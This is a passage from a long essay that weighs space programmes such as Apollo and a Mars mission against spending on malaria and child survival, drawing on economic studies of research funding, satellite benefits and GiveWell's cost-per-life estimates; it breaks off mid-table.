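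Biomedicine, the part of science closest to relieving disease, already has trained people waiting for funding, which is a problem for the argument about bright minds. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* discusses a study that used tax and census records to follow staff in laboratories whose grants were eventually renewed, sometimes after a lapse. It reports that these lapses push some people out of the field. Funding malaria researchers who can't get grants would be a quicker way to expand malaria research than retraining rocket engineers.

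### Whether Apollo inspired careers

Stuhlinger expected exciting problems to attract recruits, whatever happened to salaries. In 2009, for the fortieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, *Nature* polled about 800 researchers who had recently published in it, and roughly half said that Apollo had inspired them to become scientists.

The poll is poor evidence of how many scientists Apollo created, though it is good evidence of how scientists remember their childhoods. It left out people who loved the Moon landings but didn't become scientists, and nobody can know what they would have done if the landings had never happened. A child who took a telescope into the garden every night might have become a physicist anyway. The poll also can't distinguish a new scientist from a would-be biologist who switched to rockets, which is what critics in 1963 feared.

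The share of Americans working as research scientists and engineers was rising before Apollo. Romer's figures show it climbing from 1950, eleven years before Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon, and engineers had been a growing share of the workforce since about 1900. The share of research scientists and engineers kept rising during the 1960s and levelled off as Apollo wound down. That timing might suggest Apollo drew people into these jobs, but the government was also paying for student loans and graduate fellowships under the National Defense Education Act of 1958, and the armed forces were hiring.

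Fieldhouse and Mertens come closer to showing cause and effect, because they chose budget changes that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. But they measured the effect of money, and their results don't distinguish a student who stays for a doctorate because a fellowship has become available from one who stays because they saw Neil Armstrong on television. To isolate the effect of inspiration, researchers would have to compare similar children who were more and less exposed to the landings, perhaps those in towns with good and bad television reception. Nobody seems to have done this for Apollo, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

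### What it takes to change a scientist's subject

The NIH gives most of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues calls for work on topics it has chosen, with money set aside for the winners. Its staff say they use these calls to fill gaps in the agency's research. One call was for new technologies to study the microbes in the human body. Another, issued after the Zika outbreak of 2016, covered a Zika vaccine and defences against many other germs.

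A scientist who wants this money must decide how much to change her research to fit the call for proposals. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to estimate the cost of changing research direction.

He first needed to measure how close each scientist already was to each call. He compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using the method by which PubMed, a government index of medical papers, suggests related articles. The method gives every topic *j* in a document *x* a weight:

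w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often it appears in document x. To compare two documents, the method multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Two papers that both discuss a rare parasite at length therefore score much higher than two that both mention cells.

Myers then examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The scientist applied in about 5 of every 10,000 pairings. He estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money offered, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect, because more money attracts more of them. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the extra money needed to make up for a given loss of similarity.

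Similarity affected the decision to apply far more than money did. In one set of estimates in Myers's online appendix, raising similarity by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, increased the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while raising money by one standard deviation increased it by 4.1 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

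Myers estimates in his appendix that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist's subject by one standard deviation. He gives the same multiple in the abstract of his 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, and equates it with an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, he describes the amount only as substantial.

The change in research topic that this funding buys is small. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, while an average one would test a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Getting the team to accept the average project instead of the very similar one requires four times the funding.

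Some of the reasons are practical, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also know most about their own subject and tend to like it. Even so, the NIH does not pay four times as much for targeted work. In Myers's comparisons, its targeted awards were about 8 to 22 percent larger than similar open ones, presumably because most winners were already working close to the topic. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. The published version is more favourable to directed research, and suggests that the extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists go after the targeted grants.

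### From rockets to malaria

Myers estimated the funding needed to get biomedical scientists to make small moves into work they could already do, so his estimate can't be used to predict what a move from rocket engines to malaria would cost. Extending it to five steps of one standard deviation, each multiplying the required funding by 4, gives about a thousandfold increase, but that figure is worthless because his data don't cover moves that large. The estimate does suggest that grants for malaria research would mainly attract people who already study something similar.

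Similarity between papers is also a better guide to whether laboratory scientists can change fields than to whether engineers can. Someone who writes software to track satellites can learn to write software that tracks vaccine supplies, although the two jobs share almost no technical vocabulary. People who manage large projects or test equipment for reliability can make similar moves, but a specialist in combustion would have more to learn.

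Scientists and engineers do move when jobs appear, but they often stay close to their subject. Kantor and Whalley used patents to trace individual inventors and found that those in space industries moved to counties that already had the right expertise for the space race, while staying in the same field. For many rocket engineers, the closest alternative to space is aircraft or missiles, and Goolsbee found that defence spending strongly affects their pay. If Congress cancelled a Mars programme, its engineers would more probably go to Boeing's other divisions than to a malaria laboratory, so working on Mars probably keeps them from improving aircraft or weapons.

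Changing fields is easier early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Many of these changes were small, and a typical larger one was from physics to astronomy.

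The applicants who changed subject were at a modest disadvantage. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. Once enrolled, those who had changed were about 11 percent less likely to graduate at any given time. They published about as much as their classmates, and other researchers cited them about as often. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, although that result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

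Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that established researchers who change direction publish less successfully and attract fewer citations, perhaps because their expertise, reputation and contacts all belong to the old field. A 21-year-old student choosing between aerospace and public health is therefore much easier to redirect than a 45-year-old engineer who has spent a career on turbopumps, and an appeal to "the greatest minds" makes most sense when it is aimed at people still at university.

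### Whether poverty is short of engineers

People began asking in the 1960s why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not fix its slums. The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in his book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) and again in a 2011 article. He accepted that politics was part of the answer, since poor people have little power and reforms threaten those who have more. But he argued that will and money were not enough to solve many social problems, because nobody knew what would work.

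Landing on the Moon was extremely hard, but the goal was clear and the physics was well understood. Engineers could break the job into parts, test each part on the ground and see at once whether it had failed. Everyone involved, including the astronauts, wanted the rocket to work.

Schooling, one of Nelson's examples, has few of these advantages. A method that succeeds with one teacher may fail with another who follows the same instructions. Results take years to appear, and parents, teachers and officials disagree about what counts as success. Even when a method is proven, thousands of separate schools have to adopt it and keep using it. Nelson thought know-how had advanced quickly in fields where people can run controlled tests and copy the results reliably, and slowly in others. Adding aerospace engineers to a school board would not make education one of the fast fields. Paine's remark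 to Abernathy about child's play made much the same point.

In 1965 Governor Pat Brown of California hired aerospace companies to study four public problems for about $100,000 each. North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo command module, studied transport; Lockheed studied the state's information systems; Aerojet-General studied waste; and its subsidiary Space-General studied crime. The sociologist Ida Hoos, who examined this kind of work in detail, argued that methods developed for weapons and spacecraft were badly suited to problems whose aims people dispute. In crime policy, for example, people disagree about how to weigh punishment against rehabilitation, and engineers cannot settle that by calculation, as they can the thrust a rocket needs to reach orbit.

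Nelson's argument is strongest for problems of this sort, but a good deal of suffering has other causes. Some of it continues because a product doesn't exist or costs too much. In the 1990s, epidemics of group A meningitis were killing thousands of people in a belt of African countries, and the large drug companies had no vaccine at a price those countries could afford. The obstacle was the chemical step of joining a sugar from the bacterium to a protein so that the immune system remembers the sugar. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration developed an efficient way to do this, and the Serum Institute of India used it to make a vaccine for less than 50 cents a dose. Mass vaccination began in 2010, and that type of meningitis has nearly disappeared from the region.

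Know-how can also come from more distant fields. Vaccines spoil in the heat, and health workers in hot countries once could not tell whether a particular vial was still good. A small label that darkens permanently as it absorbs heat solved this problem, using a material first developed to monitor food. It went onto polio vaccine in 1996. Xiang and colleagues give the larger example of the physicists who took up biology and helped to found molecular biology.

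In each case the outsiders supplied something specific that other people were ready to use. Health ministries already ran vaccination campaigns, so they could easily adopt a better vaccine or label. Clever engineering can fail to help when no one is ready to use it. In about 2007 the physicist Lowell Wood, a veteran of the American missile-defence programme, suggested shooting down malarial mosquitoes with lasers. Engineers at the company Intellectual Ventures built a device that could pick out a mosquito in flight and kill it in the laboratory. But a village clinic with unreliable electricity has more use for bed nets, and the developers later turned much of their attention to crop pests.

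In the spring of 2020, when hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators for Covid patients, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a simple one in 37 days. American regulators authorised it for emergency use on 30 April, and NASA offered the design to manufacturers for free. The engineers had no background in making medical devices and relied on doctors to tell them what a ventilator must do. They remained NASA employees and went back to working on spacecraft afterwards.

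## What space programmes return to people on Earth

NASA's ventilator is a small example of how space programmes are said to benefit the public in ways that have little to do with space. Some people mean economic growth: NASA pays firms to solve hard problems, and the solutions are supposed to make other industries more productive. Others mean satellites used to warn people of storms and failing harvests. An astronomer may mean that it is good to know how old the universe is. These arguments need separate evidence, because a weather satellite can save thousands of lives even if Apollo did not make American factories more efficient.

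### What Apollo's contracts did for industry

NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at the work. These firms might have prospered anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms would exaggerate the effect of NASA's money. To avoid this problem, Kantor and Whalley used the CIA's Cold War estimates of Soviet space technology, which have since been declassified. Soviet engineers chose technologies to suit the task and their own strengths, so their choices indicate what spaceflight required without reflecting NASA's preference for promising American firms.

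In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley measured how closely the scientific terms in American patents from before 1958 matched those in the CIA's estimates, and used this to score each industry in each county. They counted industries that scored above the median as ready for space work. They followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties through the manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992, comparing ready industries with unready ones before and after the space race began. They also used industries that got little from NASA to remove local trends unrelated to space. Transport equipment and electronics, the two they treated as space industries, received nearly 90 percent of NASA's manufacturing contract money.

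Suppose, for example, that electronics output grows by 60 percent in a ready county and 20 percent in an unready one, a gap of 40 percentage points. Over the same years, other industries grow by 15 percent in the first county and 10 percent in the second. That 5-point gap probably reflects something local, such as a growing population. Subtracting it leaves 35 points as the effect of the space race.

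In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the favoured companies grew by 35 to 50 percent. Kantor and Whalley detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. The favoured companies hired more people and bought more machines, but their total factor productivity, the output from each combined unit of labour and capital, did not rise. New technology can take decades to spread, yet Whalley said the effects were not much bigger around 1990 than in the 1960s and 1970s.

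The published article estimates the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from one extra dollar of government spending, at about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as typical of government spending in general. If contractors had met NASA's orders entirely with idle workers and machines, output should have risen by closer to a full dollar for each dollar spent. The low figure suggests that they diverted some people and equipment from work for other customers, which fits Goolsbee's findings on engineers' pay. NASA got its spacecraft, but the country probably gave up some other goods so that they could be built.

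Readers who look up this research may find a very different multiplier, 1.6, in the 2023 draft. That was close to the 1.8 that Kantor and Whalley then cited as normal for local spending. They called the economic effects "meaningful" in the draft but "only modest" in the published abstract, and they don't explain the change in the abstract or in their interview. Part of the reason may be that they dropped a step that scaled up value added, which is what a firm adds to the materials it buys, to total output. American manufacturers' sales were then a little over twice their value added, so leaving out this step would lower the multiplier from 1.6 to about 0.75. Something else must have changed too. The draft also gave a social return of 77 percent a year, but this was calculated from the same output estimates, so it shouldn't be quoted beside the new multiplier.

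The study covers manufacturing contractors and omits NASA's own research centres, universities, foreign countries and all American businesses outside manufacturing, so Kantor and Whalley regarded their draft estimate of spillovers as a lower limit. But contractors did most of Apollo's work. Kantor explains the missing spillovers by saying that the programme "cobbled together" existing ideas and developed them faster. He would expect more spillovers from spending on basic science. *Defining Innovatisation* treats Apollo as an example of work done mainly for prestige, in which technical performance matters regardless of cost. Factory owners who have to watch costs may find little to copy in machines built that way.

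### Civilian research and the whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole economy and reach a much more favourable result. Their data cover the research money that Congress voted for NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the departments of defence and energy from 1947 to 2019. They looked for large changes (rises of at least 5 percent or cuts of at least 2.5 percent after inflation) and read committee reports, speeches and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They count 257 such changes in the December 2025 version of the paper and 218 in the February 2026 update of a companion paper, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*.

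Congress's reasons matter because it sometimes raises research spending to fight a recession, and the recovery that follows could then look like a result of the research. Fieldhouse and Mertens set aside 46 changes of this sort, including the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. They kept the money for putting a man on the Moon, since Congress had voted it for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. For each delay of *h* quarters they then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is:

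y(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

Here z(t) is the change in research funding in quarter t, divided by the existing stock of research, and y(t + h) is productivity h quarters later. They estimated γ(h), the effect of z(t) on y(t + h), for delays of up to 60 quarters, or 15 years. The controls include earlier productivity, businesses' own research and share prices in high-technology industries, in case Congress tends to fund research when progress is already on the way.

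Business productivity doesn't change for several years after the government increases funding for civilian research, then rises slowly. A 1 percent increase in the government's stock of research raises productivity by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. Valuable patents start to increase before productivity does, as one would expect if research were the cause. Military research has no such lasting effect, at least within 15 years.

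Some of the gain comes from the additional schools, roads and sewers that states and cities build after civilian research funding rises. After allowing for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 percent increase in the stock of civilian research alone raises output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so each dollar added to it yields roughly $1.50 of extra output a year (0.06 divided by 0.039). Their own more careful estimates put the return at 140 to 210 percent.

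NASA's budget contains some of the largest changes in the data, so Apollo might have been driving the whole result. But productivity still rose by about 0.2 percent in the estimate that excluded NASA. In the estimate that used only NASA, it rose by about the same amount, but later. This is the best evidence that space research raises productivity, but the NASA-only estimate depends heavily on a single episode, because NASA's funding had one enormous rise and one enormous fall. The years after the fall were also those of the oil crises.

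### Whether both results can be right

| | Kantor and Whalley | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
|---|---|---|
| Money studied | NASA's contracts with manufacturers | Research funding for five federal agencies |
| Outcome | Manufacturing in 86 urban counties | Productivity of all American business |
| Years of outcome data | 1947–1992 | 1948–2021 |
| Main result | Multiplier of 0.3, no detectable gain in productivity | Productivity up 0.2 percent, returns of 140 to 210 percent |
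| Main weakness | Cannot detect benefits that reach every county equally | Cannot trace a benefit to a particular project |

The multiplier measures how output responds to the spending, while the rate of return mostly measures what people do with the knowledge years later, so the two don't contradict each other. The studies do disagree about productivity, but much of that disagreement could come from their different methods. Suppose Apollo led to a better computer chip that reached factories in Ohio as quickly as factories in Los Angeles. Productivity would rise in both places, so Kantor and Whalley's subtraction would give zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens would count the gain, along with benefits to airlines, shops and telephone companies. They would also include results from NASA's laboratories and the universities it funded, which did the more basic research.

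This doesn't fully reconcile them. In the 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley also compared entire industries across the country and found that NASA's industries had become larger but no more productive than the rest. Any large gain from Apollo must therefore have gone mainly to other industries, or to all industries about equally. That may have happened, but nobody has shown how.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for choosing between space and other research. Even if Fieldhouse and Mertens are entirely right, their result favours civilian research in general, since the other agencies produced the same gain in productivity without NASA, and somewhat sooner. They also cite Gazzani and colleagues, who found that spillovers from publicly funded patents were greatest for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and smaller for NASA. Clancy, in *Government Funding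 for R&D and Productivity Growth*, describes a calculation by Jones and Summers in which the average dollar of research, public or private, probably yields several dollars of benefit. Growth would therefore be a reason to prefer space research to malaria research only if malaria research were unusually unproductive.

### What an "economic impact" total counts

NASA's own figures are more flattering. In a study released in 2024, the agency credited itself with more than $75.6 billion of American output in fiscal 2023, about three times its budget. ExecutiveGov (2024) reports that an official pointed out how small NASA's share of federal spending is, which makes the total sound like a bargain.

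Totals like this come from input-output models, which are tables of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose NASA pays a contractor $100. The contractor spends $50 of it on parts, the parts maker spends $25 on metal, and so on down the chain. Adding up all the sales gives:

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200

In the model, $100 of spending generates $200 of output, or more if the model includes what workers buy with their wages. An analysis in *Space Power Volume 11 Number 1* (1992) estimated an average ratio of output to spending of 2.1 for NASA's 1987 purchases. The ratio was above 10 for several states because they had few NASA contracts but made parts for NASA contractors in other states.

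The calculation traces spending, so it would give a similar ratio if the government bought hospitals or statues instead. It assumes that every supplier has spare workers and machines, so that no other orders are delayed. It also leaves out what taxpayers would have bought with the same money, which would have started chains of sales too. The total therefore measures economic activity, and the net benefit could be much smaller or even negative. Kantor and Whalley's 0.3 isn't strictly comparable with 2.1, since it covers only local manufacturing, but they estimated it from actual changes in output, whereas the 2.1 comes from a model that assumes extra spending raises output.

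Even people who support NASA criticise these reports. NASA Watch's *NASA's Economic Impact Study Misses Much of NASA's Economic Impact* objects that the agency applies a "one size fits all" multiplier to its jobs and never traces a real programme's spending to the companies it paid and the people they hired. Advocates of a bigger budget sometimes make the same mistake on a larger scale. Brookings' *Industrial policy for the final frontier* cites an estimate that returning to Cold War levels of space investment could "inject" $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion into the American economy over twenty years, but that money is only a cost until someone shows what it would buy.

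For the UK Space Agency's *Returns and Benefits from Public Space Investments 2021* (2021), consultants reviewed earlier studies and found the benefits too varied for "quantitative summary". They also separated direct effects, including later sales by the firm that received the money, from benefits to other people. This distinction matters because a subsidised company gains from its sales, but its customers might otherwise have bought from a competitor.

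### Spin-offs, and buying the thing itself

Spin-offs are the most popular evidence that space programmes benefit people on Earth, and the hardest to quantify. Kantor and Whalley's draft mentions magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as a technology NASA contributed to enough to call it a spin-off. But chemists and physicists developed MRI from a 1940s laboratory technique, and NASA's contribution was to improve the computer processing of the images.

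How much credit a space programme deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a device is worth $500 million a year to patients, and space research made it available two years early. The programme deserves credit for $1 billion of benefit, but not for the later years of use, because by then someone else would have produced the device. Lists of spin-offs almost never include an estimate of how much earlier each one became available.

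Integrated circuits are probably the best example of a technology that Apollo advanced. By a widely repeated estimate, the spacecraft's guidance computer took about 60 percent of all those made in the United States in 1963, when they were too expensive for most other buyers. The orders gave manufacturers practice in making chips cheaply and reliably. But the Air Force soon bought more of them for its Minuteman missiles, so Apollo may have advanced the industry by a few years at most. In surveys taken shortly after the Moon landings, which Kantor and Whalley cite, space scientists also judged NASA's part in developing technology to have been mostly incremental.

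Stuhlinger's answer to people who just wanted a heart monitor was that a very hard goal produces things nobody would have thought to order. He had a point, since a government can't buy a technology that no one has imagined. But hard goals exist on Earth too, and Amitai Etzioni, the sociologist who attacked Apollo in 1964, argued in The National Interest's *The Apollo Project Question No One Dares Ask* (2019) that missions here should also produce spillovers. He had never denied that Apollo produced some, though he wrote that even burning fifty billion dollars would give off some heat and light. Making a vaccine that needs no refrigerator poses difficult problems, and if chemists solve them, the world gets the vaccine as well as whatever they discovered along the way.

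### Storms, harvests and epidemics

Satellites that observe the Earth are meant to help people, so the case for them doesn't depend on spin-offs. Their effects are also easier to test. After Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey in 2012, scientists at the European weather centre reran their forecasts without data from polar-orbiting satellites. The original forecasts had given days of warning, but without that data, the forecasts made four or five days ahead gave no useful sign that the storm would strike the New Jersey coast.

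A forecast saves people only if they hear it and have somewhere to go. An American weather satellite photographed the cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in November 1970, and at least 300,000 people died. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, also very powerful, killed roughly 4,000. By then Bangladesh had built concrete shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. Forecasts had also improved a great deal, so satellites deserve some of the credit for the lower death toll, but not all of it.

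Stuhlinger's hope that satellites would watch over crops has come true. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which the eye can't see. Scientists combine the two in a vegetation index:

index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Analysts use satellite images to calculate the normalized difference vegetation index, which compares how much near-infrared and red light the land reflects. A green field that reflects 50 percent of the near-infrared light and 8 percent of the red scores 0.72, while a parched one that reflects 40 percent and 30 percent scores 0.14. By comparing this month's score with scores from the same month in earlier years, analysts can see a drought damaging crops across a whole region months before people begin to starve. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the American aid agency USAID set up in 1985, combines satellite images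 with food prices and reports from the ground.

The network began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in late 2010. Donors sent most of their money after the United Nations declared a famine the following July, and about 260,000 people died. In 2025 the network went offline for months when the American government froze foreign aid, although the satellites kept taking pictures. Stuhlinger had expected politics to hinder food distribution, and it has also hindered the response to warnings.

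Disease mapping has a similar record. In late 2006 NASA scientists and their colleagues saw unusually warm seas, heavy rain and fresh vegetation around East Africa, conditions that favour the mosquitoes that carry Rift Valley fever. They warned health agencies two to six weeks before the outbreak, earlier than anyone had before. The outbreak still killed about 300 people. As is usual with warnings, nobody can say how many more would have died without it.

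Estimates of the benefits in money are rarer. The US Geological Survey, which gives away images from the Landsat satellites, asked users what they would be willing to pay for them and estimated the benefit at $3.45 billion for 2017. Landsat 8, one of the two satellites then in service, had cost less than $1 billion. What people say they would pay can differ from what they actually pay, and many of the users were companies and officials in rich countries. Still, this is a far better measure than an impact total, because it is based on what the images are worth to people rather than how much NASA spent on them. *Space Exploration and Economic Growth* (Corrado, 2023) reports that satellites have also improved shipping, disaster response and estimates of economic activity.

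### Etzioni's "Moon-Doggle"

In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) wrote that history had been "surprisingly kind" to the thesis of his 1964 book, *The Moon-Doggle*. He wrote that the greatest benefits of space programmes, such as weather satellites and intelligence gathering, had all come from near space, and that unmanned craft had proved cheaper and safer than crewed ones.

The dates mostly support him. NASA launched its first weather satellite in April 1960, a year before Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal, on a rocket derived from a military missile. The Department of Defense developed the satellite navigation system GPS. GPS also shows why Fieldhouse and Mertens are cautious about their result for military research, since the first GPS satellite went up in 1978 and most civilians had no use for the system until well over 15 years later. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*,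 find that the biggest surge in American space patents came in the 1990s, two decades after the last Moon landing. Satellites and communications drove it, at a time when regulators were giving commercial operators radio frequencies and licences. Patents can't prove that these rules caused the surge, but it plainly didn't result from the Moon landings.

His argument about astronauts is weaker. The director of the Geological Survey said in the 1960s that the idea for Landsat came largely from photographs that Mercury and Gemini crews had taken in orbit. From 2006, NASA offered private companies money to develop vehicles that could supply the crew of the International Space Station, and then contracts to fly them. This helped SpaceX build the Falcon 9 rocket, which made launching satellites much cheaper. According to Gaetani and Whalley, the number of working satellites rose from 3,371 in 2020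 to 11,539 in 2024. In both cases people in space contributed something useful, but they were a few hundred kilometres above Earth, and NASA could have commissioned the photographs or the cheaper rocket without them.

Etzioni's distinction between near and deep space is therefore more convincing than his distinction between robots and people. A Mars programme would have to offer benefits on Earth other than the satellites that defenders of space often mention, because governments can buy those separately for much less than the cost of a crewed voyage. Sister Mary could have supported all of those satellites and still opposed the flight to Mars.

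### Knowledge for its own sake

Etzioni also overstated his case when he wrote in 2019 that exploring the Moon had led to "no major scientific discoveries". Apollo's astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, which geologists used to work out the ages of the Moon's craters. They now use those ages to date surfaces on other planets. The samples also led most geologists to conclude that the Moon formed after something the size of Mars struck the young Earth. Three Soviet robots brought back about 300 grams between them. Robots have become far more capable since, and Etzioni was right that most of the great discoveries in space have come from robots and telescopes. Two astronomers at Bell Laboratories first detected the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, from the ground in New Jersey, although Etzioni listed it as something an orbiting satellite had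 detected. They used an antenna that their employer had built for experiments with an early communications satellite.

Discoveries such as the origin of the Moon don't feed anyone, and whether they count as a return at all depends on a disagreement in ethics. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham valued only happiness and the absence of suffering, so for them such knowledge matters only if it pleases people or leads to something useful. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought knowledge was good in itself, even if it made nobody happier, but he offered no formula for deciding how much relief of suffering a society should give up for a given discovery.

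One economic test of space science is how much people are willing to pay for it. NASA's science programmes cost about $7.3 billion in 2026, or about $21 for each person in the United States. One person can enjoy knowledge without leaving less for anyone else, so small benefits to many people can add up to a large value. By this test, if the average American would gladly give $21 a year to learn about distant galaxies and the ancient climate of Mars, the science is worth its cost to the people who pay for it. Polls on NASA don't show whether this is so, because they measure general support rather than willingness to pay a particular price. Data that Etzioni quotes from the National Research Council suggest that only a small part of the public follows space exploration closely at any one time. Many of the others may still be pleased that someone is doing it.

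Whalley advised judging Apollo by how much one values sending a person to the Moon and bringing them back. The same test would suit a search for life on Mars, provided people know what they would be paying for. Etzioni complained that the public hears "life" and imagines a civilisation, when NASA is looking for organic material. He thought a more candid description would allow the country to argue honestly about what such a discovery is worth.

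People who value knowledge for itself can also find it outside space research. Biologists still don't fully understand how the malaria parasite evades the immune system, which is as real a gap in human knowledge as the history of water on Mars. Filling it might also lead to a better vaccine. Someone could reasonably find Mars more wonderful, and only a space programme can explore it, but the intrinsic value of knowledge is a reason to fund both kinds of research.

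## What it costs to save a child's life

About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, according to the latest United Nations estimates in WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). About 2.3 million were newborns. Premature birth caused 36 percent of the newborn deaths and complications of labour caused 21 percent. Among the 2.6 million children who died after their first month, the main causes were malaria (17 percent), pneumonia (16 percent) and diarrhoea (12 percent), according to UNICEF's *Key facts and findings* (2026).

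Sister Mary wrote to Stuhlinger about starving children. Severe malnutrition directly killed more than 100,000 children in 2024 and left many others too weak to survive an infection. But infections cause far more deaths, so outside a famine, someone who shares her concern may save more children with mosquito nets or vaccines than with grain.

The number of deaths has more than halved since 2000. The death rate fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. At the current pace, another 27.3 million children will die between 2025 and 2030. If every country met the UN's target for 2030, the total would be 8.2 million lower.

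These figures end just before the aid cuts of 2025, and only projections cover the period since. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected 4.8 million child deaths for 2025, the first rise in a generation. Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 4.6 million. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated the 200,000 additional deaths from how child health had followed health spending in the past, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Child deaths under 5 believed to be rising for first time*. Their figure for 2024 is 300,000 lower than the UN's, a larger gap than the projected rise.

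The same researchers estimate that 12 million more children will die by 2045 if global health funding stays 20 percent below its 2024 level, and 16 million if it stays 30 percent below, according to Michigan Public (2025). In September 2026 UNICEF was still warning that falling aid could reverse the decline in deaths, according to Vetogate's *الأمم المتحدة* (2026). The cuts have very probably killed children already, but it may take years of surveys to learn how many. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* notes that representative data are missing from the places that depend on emergency aid.

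### From a $6 net to a life saved

*Our Top Charities*, a guide from GiveWell, an American non-profit that researches where donations do the most good, puts the average cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $5,500. The figure covers money that GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets. The cost per life is much higher than the price of a net, which is about $6 including delivery, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it and donors have to pay for their nets too.

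GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the calculation for Uganda, where nets were cheaper than average. Here is what $1 million buys:

| Step | Estimate for Uganda | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delivering one net | $4.25 | 235,000 nets |
| Share of nets in use | 63% | 148,000 nets |
| People under each net | 1.8 | 267,000 people |
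| Share of them under five | 17% | 45,000 children |
| Protection from each net | 2 years | 90,000 years of protection |
| Yearly deaths linked to malaria without nets | 0.64% of children | 576 deaths |
| Reduction from sleeping under a net | 51% | 294 deaths prevented |
| Allowance for what other funders would have done | −32% | 200 deaths prevented |

Dividing $1 million by 200 gives $5,000 per death prevented.

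Some of these inputs are measurements and others are close to guesses. The number of people under each net comes from household surveys by the Against Malaria Foundation, reduced by 6 percent because people tend to tell interviewers what they want to hear. The 63 percent figure for net use is based on about 70 percent in the original trials, which GiveWell cuts by a tenth because trial staff often encouraged families to hang their nets. Campaigns usually hand out nets every three years, but nets tear and lose insecticide, so each net gives roughly two years of full protection.

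The death rate is harder to establish, since most children who die in rural Uganda never see a doctor who could record the cause. GiveWell starts with estimates from the Global Burden of Disease, an international effort to estimate what people die of. It then assumes that for every death attributed to malaria, malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths attributed to other causes. For example, a child weakened by repeated malaria may die of pneumonia.

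The 51 percent comes from randomised trials, in which researchers gave nets to some villages or households and not to others. A 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, found that distributing treated nets reduced malaria cases by 45 percent compared with no nets. Since only about 70 percent of people in those trials used the nets, the reduction for someone who did should be about 64 percent (0.45 divided by 0.70). GiveWell then takes off 11 percent because mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide, 5 percent for possible flaws in the trials, and 5 percent for differences between the trials and present campaigns:

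0.64 × 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.51

It assumes that nets reduce deaths by the same proportion as cases. In the two trials that measured severe malaria, nets reduced it by 44 percent, which supports the assumption, though not very precisely.

The last step accounts for other organisations that buy nets. The biggest is the Global Fund, which pools governments' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. If it would have paid for some of these nets anyway, the donor can't take credit for all the lives they save.

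The $5,500 average combines grants like this one in several countries, weighted by size and rounded up to the nearest $500. It may also include lives saved among older children and adults. In GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, an account of a $96 million grant made in December 2024, the worked example for Nigeria gives an initial cost of $5,875 per child's death prevented and a final cost of $4,300 per life saved. The final cost is lower, even after a deduction for other funders, only because it also counts older people. The whole grant was expected to prevent the deaths of about 17,000 young children and 10,000 older children and adults.

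### How easily the answer moves

The Uganda calculation fits on one line:

cost per death prevented = c ÷ (t × m × r × (1 − d))

Here c is the cost of getting one more young child under a net ($22.15), t is the years of protection, m the yearly death rate from malaria, r the reduction from using a net, and d the allowance for other funders. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

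| Change | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| Nets protect for 1.5 years instead of 2 | $6,700 |
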